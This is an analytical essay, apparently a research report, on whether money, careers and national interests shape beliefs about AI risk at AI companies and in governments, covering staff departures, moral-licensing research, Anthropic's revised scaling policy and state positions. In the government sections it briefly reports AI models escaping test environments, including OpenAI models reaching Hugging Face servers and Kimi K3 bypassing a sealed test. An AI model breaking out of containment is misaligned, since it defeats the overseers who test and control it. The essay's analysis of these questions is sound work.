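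The experiments on motivated belief support the objection, since a bias that people noticed would be easier to correct. They do not show whether money or colleagues matter more. In the trial by Hanlon and colleagues, owning fossil-fuel shares did not turn people against climate action, but the stakes were tiny compared with those at an AI company. Nolan reported that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have shares worth $20 million, and a delay that reduced the company's value by 5% would cost them $1 million.

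Some Anthropic employees have pledged much of their equity to charity, and the company adds to their gifts. This removes the temptation of personal luxury, but the employees still have an interest in a high share price because they will have more to give to good work if the company does well.

Pay also affects who leaves. Shares usually vest (become the employee's to keep) only after a certain time, which gives worried employees a reason to stay. If this cut the proportion of them who left each year from 30% to 20%, the long-run average in the thousand-person example would be 6.3% instead of 5.9%, so generous pay would make the company slightly more worried. But the average would fall back to 5.9% if, each year, one in ten of the worried employees who stayed came to hold the 5% view, perhaps because it made staying more comfortable.

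### Leaving loudly

Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Mills (2026) quotes him in *Scoop* as saying he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still had shares in OpenAI. Giving up money makes a warning more credible. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr reported that when Robinson resigned from OpenAI the next month, some readers suggested that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold.

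Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If his impression, formed over a short stay, is right, staff who see the danger from AI clearly may still hold convenient beliefs about their rivals.

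A resignation can make the remaining staff more worried if enough people hear about it. In the example, an employee who puts the risk at 30% leaves and is replaced by an average recruit who puts it at 7.5%, so the sum of the staff's estimates falls by 22.5 percentage points. If the resignation persuades five colleagues to raise their estimates from 5% to 10%, the sum rises by 25 points, which more than makes up for the loss. By paddo's count, Coxon's announcement got 169 million views, 28 times as many as the 2024 resignation announcement of Jan Leike, who led one of OpenAI's safety teams.

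Senior colleagues at Anthropic then publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said. They may have believed it all along, in which case he changed what people were willing to say more than what they thought. That could still affect newer staff, who might otherwise have assumed from their colleagues' silence that they weren't worried. But Coxon also called on other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). If the worried ones respond by leaving quietly, the average level of concern among staff will fall after all.

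Robinson mainly objected to how working at OpenAI affects people. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he led the work on safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and he blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. He said the company learns by trial and error, which guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as its systems become more capable. He also criticised the optimistic assumption that problems will be sorted out. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that AI developers should run like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

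A culture of quick launches could make anyone less cautious, however worried they were when they arrived. It could also drive cautious people out, as it did Robinson. OpenAI has lost a series of safety leaders since 2024, and Gizmodo lists two safety-related teams that the company disbanded, one in 2024 and another in February 2026. Even if a disbanded team's members stay, fewer people at the company have the job of raising awkward questions.

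### Dismissals and silence

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that it was his job to talk to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that OpenAI objected to how he did so, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

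Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without knowing what information was involved. Joshua Achiam, who had left as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, made this point in comments that ifanr reported. He did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but said OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information could justify such a serious and potentially damaging step.

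Losing three people from a staff of 1,000 would lower the average estimate in the example by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The effect on everyone else could be much larger. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If half of the 200 worried employees stopped voicing their concerns and their colleagues assumed they were calm, the staff's average estimate of the risk would appear to be 7.5% when it was really 10%. New recruits who relied on that impression might then sincerely adopt a lower estimate.

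Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar complaint earlier. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. Kokotajlo and the three dismissed researchers all had grievances against OpenAI, which is a reason for caution, but people without grievances seldom speak publicly about such things. A confidential survey of current staff would be better evidence than these accounts.

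### Should worried people leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on 8 October 2026. If all 200 worried employees in the example took this advice in the same year, the average estimate would drop to about 5.7%. If worried people also stopped applying for jobs, it would drop to 5%. The company would then be a little further below the level at which it would pay for safety unprompted, and nobody inside would be left to argue for a higher estimate.

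Carlsmith took the opposite view when he joined Anthropic. He thought the company probably did more good than harm, and that some people could do valuable safety work even at a company that was harmful overall. He also thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would then do so. Its choice would presumably depend partly on how many of its staff still thought the danger was serious.

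The case for leaving must therefore rest on effects outside the company. A developer that loses scarce researchers may progress more slowly, and those who leave can advise governments, speak freely, and perhaps make the wider field more independent. One participant in the debates about Gao's claim estimated that, weighted by talent, more than half of the people in AI safety work at frontier developers, and suggested that those companies' incentives influence how hard the whole field thinks alignment is. If that is right, governments and the public already get much of their expert advice from people whose views the companies have helped to select or shape.

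## Do safety pledges make later neglect easier?

Frontier developers have made many public promises about safety. A promise may keep staff careful, but it may also leave them feeling that they have already done their part. Psychologists call it moral licensing when people feel freer to act badly after doing, or promising to do, something good.

*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares two proposed ways that good deeds could make later misdeeds easier. People may treat good deeds as credit, which they spend on later acts they still recognise as wrong. Or they may treat good deeds as credentials, proof of good character that makes a later act look innocent. For example, a manager who has just hired a woman may feel able to prefer a man for the next job without seeming sexist.

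Suppose an AI developer has promised to test every model for its usefulness in making biological weapons, and is now considering skipping a different test. Staff who think in terms of credit may feel that the company has earned a lapse, but their estimate of the danger doesn't change, so they are free-riding in the ordinary way, with an easier conscience. Staff who think in terms of credentials may instead acquire the convenient belief that the danger is small, reasoning that a company as careful as theirs would never skip a test that mattered.

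Moral licensing could also affect people who warn about AI. An employee who signed July's open letter on slowing AI research may find it easier to go back to that research the next day.

### The original experiments

The idea of moral credentials comes from three experiments with Princeton students, reported in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In the second experiment, 132 students picked one of five applicants for a consulting job, one of whom was clearly the strongest. For some students the strongest applicant was a white woman or a black man, and for the rest it was a white man. The other four applicants were always white men.

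The students then read about another job, either selling cement to building contractors or joining a police force whose officers told racist jokes. They rated whether the job suited a man or a woman better, or a white or a black person. On the seven-point scale, 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the man or the white person. Students who had been offered a female or black star averaged 4.8, compared with 4.4 for the others.

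Choosing the best applicant takes no special goodwill. Monin and Miller compare its effect to tokenism, in which an organisation points to a few minority employees as proof of its fairness. If such an easy choice can serve as a credential, a pledge that requires almost nothing of a company might too.

Their third experiment tested whether the effect depended on the same person seeing both choices. Some students made the second choice for a different experimenter, who did not know about their first choice. They favoured a white officer about as much as students who had dealt with one experimenter throughout. The two groups averaged 4.8 and 4.9, compared with 4.2 for students without credentials. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials partly protect people's opinion of themselves, but only 30 students took part, or about ten in each group.

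### How much of the effect survives?

Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, if one person who had first done something good and one who had not were picked at random, the first would behave worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so averages like this tend to be too high. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott applied two corrections for this bias in 2019. Adjusting for the estimated number of unsuccessful studies that had gone unpublished reduced the average effect to 0.18. Adjusting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects reduced it to −0.05, which is effectively zero.

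Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The average licensing effect was 0.26 in published results and 0.02 in unpublished ones. They also separated the results by whether anyone could see what participants did.

| Was anyone watching? | Number of results | Participants | Average effect | After correction for publication bias |
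|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | about 0 |
| Partly or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Yes | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The effect seems to hold only when people have an audience, and the evidence for that comes from 546 people. The plausible range for the corrected figure is 0 to 0.79. The experiments were not randomly assigned to have an audience, and they also differed in other ways.

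Large replications have mostly failed. Xiao and colleagues repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment online with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero in the police scenario and reversed in the cement scenario, where people who had been offered a standout female candidate were less inclined to favour a man. An earlier multi-site replication of the first experiment found an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.87 among men and almost nothing among women in the original. Rotella and colleagues would expect online studies to find little effect because participants answer alone.

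AI companies make their pledges in public, which is at least the situation the surviving evidence covers. A pledge is also only an intention, and stated intentions had an average effect of 0.53, but this average comes from five results and isn't corrected for publication bias.

The evidence gives much less support to the idea that pledges lead to sincere free-riding. If people use past good behaviour to excuse later lapses only when others are watching, they are probably managing their reputations, and their private view of the danger need not change. Past good behaviour should also work best as a moral credential when the later act is open to interpretation, but Rotella and colleagues found no sign of this.

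### Licensing at work

In a company, the people who make a pledge are often not the people who later cut a corner. Some experiments suggest that people can treat their group's good deeds as licence to behave worse themselves. Rotella and colleagues left this group effect out of their analysis.

The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested something similar in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, first circulated in 2017. They hired more than 3,000 people for a short job and told some of them that the employer supported a charity. In that group, 20% more workers shirked their main task. List and Momeni argued from further variations of the experiment that licensing was responsible. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most, but the workers cheated an employer they would never meet again. Safety staff at an AI company have careers and colleagues to consider,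 and their carelessness would mainly harm outsiders.

In *License to Ill* (2013), Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong found that among 49 large American companies, those with a better record of social responsibility later treated people such as customers and employees worse. The link was stronger when the chief executive made a point of appearing moral. This study is closer to the case of an AI developer, but the companies chose their own good deeds, and a company that expects trouble has a reason to do good deeds first.

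Individuals appear to plan ahead in this way. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that people who expected to do something that might look racist first tried to show that they were not racist. In such cases people do the good deed because they expect to do the misdeed, and they might still do the misdeed if they couldn't do the good deed first.

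### A standard to be judged by

Much older research predicts that promises make people behave better. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to display a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, 76% of them agreed to have a large, ugly billboard with a similar message on their lawn, compared with 17% of people who had not been asked about the small sign. People who have acted for a cause may come to see themselves as its supporters, or may not want to look inconsistent.

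A public pledge also gives employees something to cite when they argue with their managers, and gives outsiders a standard for judging the company. Anthropic relied on this when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed safeguards the company had to have in place before its models reached certain levels of ability. Anthropic (2026) says the policy was partly "an internal forcing function", meant to make staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model.

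Anthropic reports that it built better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons in order to comply with its safety policy, and that it put the required safeguards into use in May 2025. The company is not a neutral judge of its own policy, and it might have built the filters anyway. But nobody has offered an equally specific account of an AI safety pledge leading to neglect.

The two predictions can both be right if a pledge improves the conduct it covers but weakens other precautions. The weakening would be easy to miss, because auditors usually check only what a company promised.

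### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 the White House announced safety commitments by seven AI companies. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) audited all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 items and gave each company a point for every item that its public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

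The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

Companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, so these scores understate what they did. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some signatories hardly develop models, and Apple had only five months between signing and the end of the audit.

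Early signatories tended to score higher. This could be because they had lived with the pledge for longest, as the consistency prediction implies, or because they included most of the leading developers, which had larger safety teams and more to report. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the pledge changed how companies acted. A score of 53% could therefore be higher or lower than it would have been without the pledge.

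At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that 12 companies had adopted a framework of this kind by early 2026. Not all of these frameworks resulted from the pledge, since Anthropic had published its policy eight months before the summit. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. The second, harder promise applies only when a company's safeguards fall short of its limits, and the company itself largely decides when that has happened.

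### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its policy's implied commitment to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not make them acceptably safe. It kept the safeguards already in place, but turned some stronger ones, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish non-binding safety goals, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

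Anthropic gave several reasons for easing its policy. It had struggled to tell when a model crossed one of the policy's thresholds. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had done less than it had hoped, and it thought no company could provide some of the later safeguards alone. An executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a threshold had been reached, much as a duty to delay discourages testing.

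Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that people should hold the company to the policy. The written commitment had always included exceptions. The first version allowed one in an extreme emergency, and the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that many people nevertheless thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Both disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

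Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, and wrote that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy at the start if he had thought about future changes as his critics do. This suggests that holding companies strictly to their word may lead them to promise less.

The criticism grew in November when, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than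 1,000 signatories within a week.

Anthropic announced and explained the February change in public, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it. Some signatories, such as founders of other AI companies, may gain if customers and recruits think less of Anthropic. This possible gain does not make the charges false, and most of the prominent signatories are academics with no obvious stake.

The critics describe two kinds of company. "Safety branding" suggests one that knowingly uses safety as marketing. But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, alleged motivated belief when he warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

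### Why a broken pledge does not show licensing

Licensing is only one possible reason a company might go back on a promise. Competition may have made the promise harder to keep, which is largely Anthropic's own explanation. Circumstances may have changed, for example if tests proved less informative than expected. Or the company may never have meant to keep the promise once that became difficult. Each of these explanations would fit the same public record of a pledge followed by a retreat.

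Anthropic's case does not fit moral licensing well. A company that used its pledge as a credential would want to keep the pledge and relax its safety efforts somewhere less visible. Anthropic instead gave up the part of its policy that outsiders valued most, and lost some of their trust. Its earlier good deeds could still have made the retreat feel more acceptable to staff, but there is no direct evidence of this.

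The reaction also casts doubt on the idea that people forgive a company more readily when it has a good reputation. The November statement says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. At least these critics hold Anthropic to a higher standard because of its pledges. Anthropic's leaders do cite its past sacrifices when they answer criticism. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. Outsiders can reasonably count such a delay in the company's favour, and it would be licensing only if it also made the company more careless about something else.

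### A comparison that could tell

To detect licensing, researchers would need to know what a company would have done without its pledge. Suppose they track the share of safety checks outside the pledge that each company completes, and every company starts at 70%. The table shows what they might find a year later in two cases, one where companies choose whether to pledge and one where a government invites randomly chosen companies to pledge and all of them accept.

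| What is really happening | Companies choose: pledged / did not | Chosen by lot: pledged / did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges license neglect | 60% / 70% | 60% / 70% |
| Pledges create pressure for consistency | 80% / 70% | 80% / 70% |
| Competition affects everyone | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% |
| Half of companies plan to cut back, and pledge first as cover | 60% / 70% | 65% / 65% |

Comparing companies that pledged with those that did not can rule out an industry-wide change, but it cannot separate licensing from insincerity. The lottery separates the two by spreading insincere companies evenly across both groups. The White House rounds were not a lottery, since the first companies to sign were mostly the leading developers.

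There are too few frontier developers for a lottery among them to show much, but a single company could run a similar experiment on its staff. It could remind a randomly chosen half of them about the company's safety pledges, then show everyone the same unclear test result and ask each person how dangerous the model is and whether to pay for another test. If the reminder works as a credential, it should lower people's estimates of the danger. If it works as credit, their estimates should stay the same, but they should be less willing to pay for the test. If it creates pressure for consistency, they should be more willing. Half of each group could answer privately and half in front of colleagues, to test whether an audience changes the effect.

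A new pledge could provide weaker evidence. In November 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer wholly inadequate. Monin and Miller's comparison with tokenism gives us reason to worry about small promises like this one. Researchers could record now which other precautions Anthropic and its rivals take, and check a year later whether Anthropic's have slipped further than those of companies that promised nothing.

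## Do governments' views of AI risk follow their industries' stakes?

People within a state can disagree about AI risk, so the first difficulty is deciding whose belief counts as the state's view. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". The Next Web reported that Senator Ted Cruz, from the president's party, called the risk "scary as hell". American voters also disagree.

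An official position is even further from a belief. Ministries bargain over the text, and officials who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and at 15% can both sign it. The position can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a science ministry puts the risk at 15% and an economics ministry puts it at 1%. If the prime minister moves AI policy from the science ministry to the economics ministry, the estimate behind the state's decisions falls from 15% to 1%. An election can have the same effect. This is a selection effect, like the one that hiring and resignations can produce in a company.

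Whether a state is a sincere free-rider depends on what its decision-makers really believe, and why. Public records mostly show states' positions, so they can rarely settle the question.

### How a stake could become a belief

Governments rely on AI companies to explain what the models can do, and officials may pick up the companies' optimism along with the facts. They can also pick up caution this way. In 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on a code of conduct that asks AI developers to test for biological threats, among other things. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser quoted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), said the code was "built heavily upon" promises that leading companies had made to the Biden White House.

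Governments appoint people whose views industry has already shaped. Michael used to be an executive at Uber, and the technology investor David Sacks advises President Trump on AI. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks has blamed alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". But people from industry differ in their views, so it matters which of them a government appoints. Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI and later led safety work at the US government's AI institute, warned in September of an irreversible loss of control.

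Leaders who expect growth and tax revenue from AI also have a reason to believe that it is safe. Basu argues that Trump now sees the AI boom as his own, and lists what he gets from AI, including a booming stock market, a vast building programme and a race with China that America is winning. This is a journalist's interpretation, but it fits Bénabou's suggestion that politicians come to believe in booms that their reputations depend on.

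Rivalry with another state works differently, because it can make precautions look harmful to an official who accepts the danger. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump told CBS in November that the risks were manageable. He also claimed that China did not restrict AI, and said that American rules should not leave his country in "a deep second position". His claim about China was wrong, because Chinese regulators had issued guidelines in May requiring developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Someone who wants to avoid regulation would find it convenient to believe that the rival has none, though Trump may not believe it.

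Lobbying can produce the same policies without changing anyone's beliefs. A minister who puts the risk at 15% may still oppose a safety law because a company threatens to move abroad. We could tell the difference by looking at what the government does where no company is pressing it, as Cheng and colleagues looked at what mortgage managers did with their own homes. A government that publicly calls the danger imaginary but quietly prepares for it is a strategic optimist.

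### What governments have said

The table lists some prominent positions since 2023. Its computing power figures are shares of AI supercomputer performance, estimated by Epoch AI and cited by Kraus in 2025.

| Date | State | Stake in AI | Stated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | United States, United Kingdom, China | Most of the leading developers | Signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm |
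| Nov 2023 | Rwanda | No frontier developer | Signed the same declaration |
| Nov 2023 | France, Germany, Italy | Mistral in France, Aleph Alpha in Germany | Signed it too, then opposed binding rules for general-purpose models |
| June 2024 | Holy See | None | Pope Francis called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons |
| Sept 2024 | China | About 15% of computing power | Could not rule out AI competing with humans for control |
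| Feb 2025 | United States | About 75% of computing power | Refused to sign the Paris summit statement |
| Feb 2025 | United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, but little computing power | Refused to sign the Paris summit statement |
| June 2025 | Sweden | No frontier developer | Prime minister called for a pause in rolling out the EU AI Act |
| 14 Sept 2026 | United States | Still the leader | Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" |
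| 26 Sept 2026 | United States, China | The two leaders | Agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents |
| Early Nov 2026 | United States | Still the leader | Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" |
| 16 Nov 2026 | China | Still second | Communist Party journal warned of a threat to human survival |
| 19–20 Nov 2026 | United States | Still the leader | Trump opposed "robust regulation", then spoke of "joint guardrails" with China |

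The declaration in the first three rows came from the summit at Bletchley Park in England. States with most of the world's AI industry and states with almost none signed the same text, so it cannot show any link between governments' beliefs and their industries' stakes.

### France, Germany and Italy change course

Europe's 2023 reversal fits the idea best. France had proposed extending the EU's planned AI Act to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. About 18 months later, at a meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy suddenly opposed binding rules for such models. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI Act at risk* (2023), attributes the U-turn to pressure from national AI companies. Mistral, a French start-up, had raised €105 million that June, so France had a new commercial stake shortly before its position changed.

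The three governments proposed codes of conduct that would bind only the companies that signed up, with no sanctions at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. In their joint paper, they also said that the inherent risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. That claim suits a country with a promising new developer, because it shifts responsibility from the developer to its customers.

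But a week before the meeting, all three countries had signed the Bletchley declaration, in which the signatories attributed the potential for catastrophic harm to the abilities of the most advanced models. The three governments are unlikely to have changed their view of AI in a week. More probably, different officials handled the two texts, or the governments changed their official position but not their beliefs. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a co-founder of Mistral, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral", which is an argument about cost, not danger. Italy took the same position although it had no comparable developer. ChatGPT had also come out during those 18 months, so every government had learned a good deal about what these models could do and how much money they could make.

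### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

The United States signed the Bletchley declaration under President Biden and refused to sign the Paris statement under President Trump. At Paris, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The country had the largest AI industry both times, so the change of government explains the reversal better than the size of the stake does. Kraus adds that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. This ideological objection resembles solution aversion, but it would give them a reason to doubt the danger even if America had no AI industry.

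Britain had also changed government between the two summits. It said that the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security, objections that do not suggest optimism about AI risk. The same month it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the institute gave up work on bias and freedom of speech. The institute still tests models for dangerous behaviour, and in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed one of its sealed test environments, according to The Straits Times. Britain's conduct therefore does not show the loss of concern that its refusal to sign and the institute's new name might suggest.

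Trump's statements changed much faster. On 14 September 2026 he listed fear of AI among the "hoaxes" he says opponents have used against him, and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Twelve days later, after a summit in Washington, his government and China's agreed on the incident channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Prokerala, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that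 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

America's stake in AI hardly changed over those ten weeks, so it cannot explain the shifts in what Trump said. His audiences did change. He met Xi twice, and after the midterm elections he said he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. Throughout, he held that his government can handle any danger without binding rules, a position that requires very little of the industry. If he has a settled belief about AI risk, it is probably that one.

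### China as a counterexample

China has the second-largest AI industry, and its official warnings have become stronger as that industry has grown. In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator said that future AI might replicate itself and seek power. A version published a year later added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain "under human control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

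The strongest statement came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some may read this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

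China's case suggests that a large stake does not reliably make officials play down the danger. But alarm can also serve a country's interests. A country in second place may gain from international rules that restrain the leader, and 青原 moves from the shared danger to a complaint about unilateral export controls. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame for a possible loss of control over AI?") (钟言, 2026), an earlier commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, is more pointed. It cites a July incident, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as proof that America's market-led approach can make AI go badly wrong. The commentary also faults the EU for regulation so strict that it hinders innovation, and rejects giving up AI development.

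Researchers could test whether the alarm is selective by comparing how Chinese official writers treat escapes by American models and by Chinese ones. Kimi K3's escape in August would be a good first case. Some evidence already suggests that the alarm is more than rhetoric. The guidelines on AI agents put burdens on China's own developers, and the 2024 framework described loss of control long before the OpenAI incident.

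So far, though, the alarm has not required much sacrifice. In a follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Working together to build a just and reasonable global AI governance system"), 是说新语 (2026) wants safety red lines that nobody may cross but also room for industry to experiment. In Shenzhen, Xi called AI an engine of growth. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs points out that the *Qiushi* essay does not call for slowing down. A government can therefore resemble the developers who call the danger real and keep building. Its stake in the industry may have less effect on how large it thinks the danger is than on what it thinks restraint would achieve.

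### States with little to lose

If having an AI industry biases a government's view of the danger, governments without one should see it more clearly. Most countries are in that position. 青原 cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the venture capital. Yet the other countries have not been noticeably alarmed. Sweden's prime minister wanted to pause the EU's rules. The Holy See, which has no AI industry, did call for a ban, but on autonomous weapons.

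Governments with small AI industries may say little about AI risk because they have little influence. But the theory does not clearly predict that they would be alarmed. Wanting to feel justified in doing something profitable should make officials more optimistic where the industry is large. Dread of the danger should also make them more optimistic where their country can do least about it, as in Rwanda. If both motives are at work, they could cancel out and leave no visible link between stakes and beliefs.

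Public opinion shows no simple link either. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. The United States has by far the largest AI industry but was among the least optimistic countries. Kraus reports that optimism rose by 10 percentage points in France and Germany between 2022 and 2024 but by only 4 in the United States. These questions were about everyday products, and people can like those products and still fear an AI catastrophe.

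### The fossil-fuel comparison

Climate change gives a better test because governments have argued about it for decades and we can measure their stakes by how much oil they produce. At the UN climate conference in Katowice in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped the meeting from "welcoming" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. The first three were the world's largest oil producers. If four countries were picked at random from about 195, the chance of including the top three producers would be roughly 1 in 300,000. This case is famous because it fits so well, so that figure exaggerates the strength of the general pattern. Even so, oil interests clearly influenced how these governments responded to a scientific report.

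Other cases fit less well. American oil production rose from about 9.4 million barrels a day in 2015 to 13.2 million in 2024. Over roughly the same period, the country joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and began to leave again under Trump. Oil and gas make up more than half the value of Norway's goods exports, but the country has taxed carbon since 1991 and accepts climate science, even as it keeps drilling. Norway's stake in oil and gas seems to affect what its government does more than what it says about the danger.

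Evidence about beliefs comes from citizens. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues compared 25 countries in a 2018 study and found that conservatives were much more likely than others to doubt climate change in the United States, while in most of the other countries the link was weak. It tended to be stronger in countries with higher carbon emissions per person. One interpretation is that a national stake in fossil fuels doesn't create doubt by itself, but gives politicians and companies a reason to attach doubt to an existing ideology. Trump's decision to file AI risk alongside climate change as a hoax may be an early sign of this in AI. (Climate negotiators also tend to favour fairness principles that suit their own countries, but that is a dispute about who should pay.)

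In one respect, the comparison with climate change makes the theory look stronger than it is. Governments share a scientific body that estimates how much the world is likely to warm, so a government that rejects its findings stands out. No one provides an equally authoritative estimate of the risk from AI, so a government that puts it at 1% may simply agree with some of the experts.

### How little a dozen countries can show

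No dataset appears to match countries' stakes in AI with their officials' estimates of the danger, and even a good one would be small. With twelve countries, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, which would be respectable in political research, a study of twelve countries would detect it only about 15% of the time. Researchers would need around 85 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

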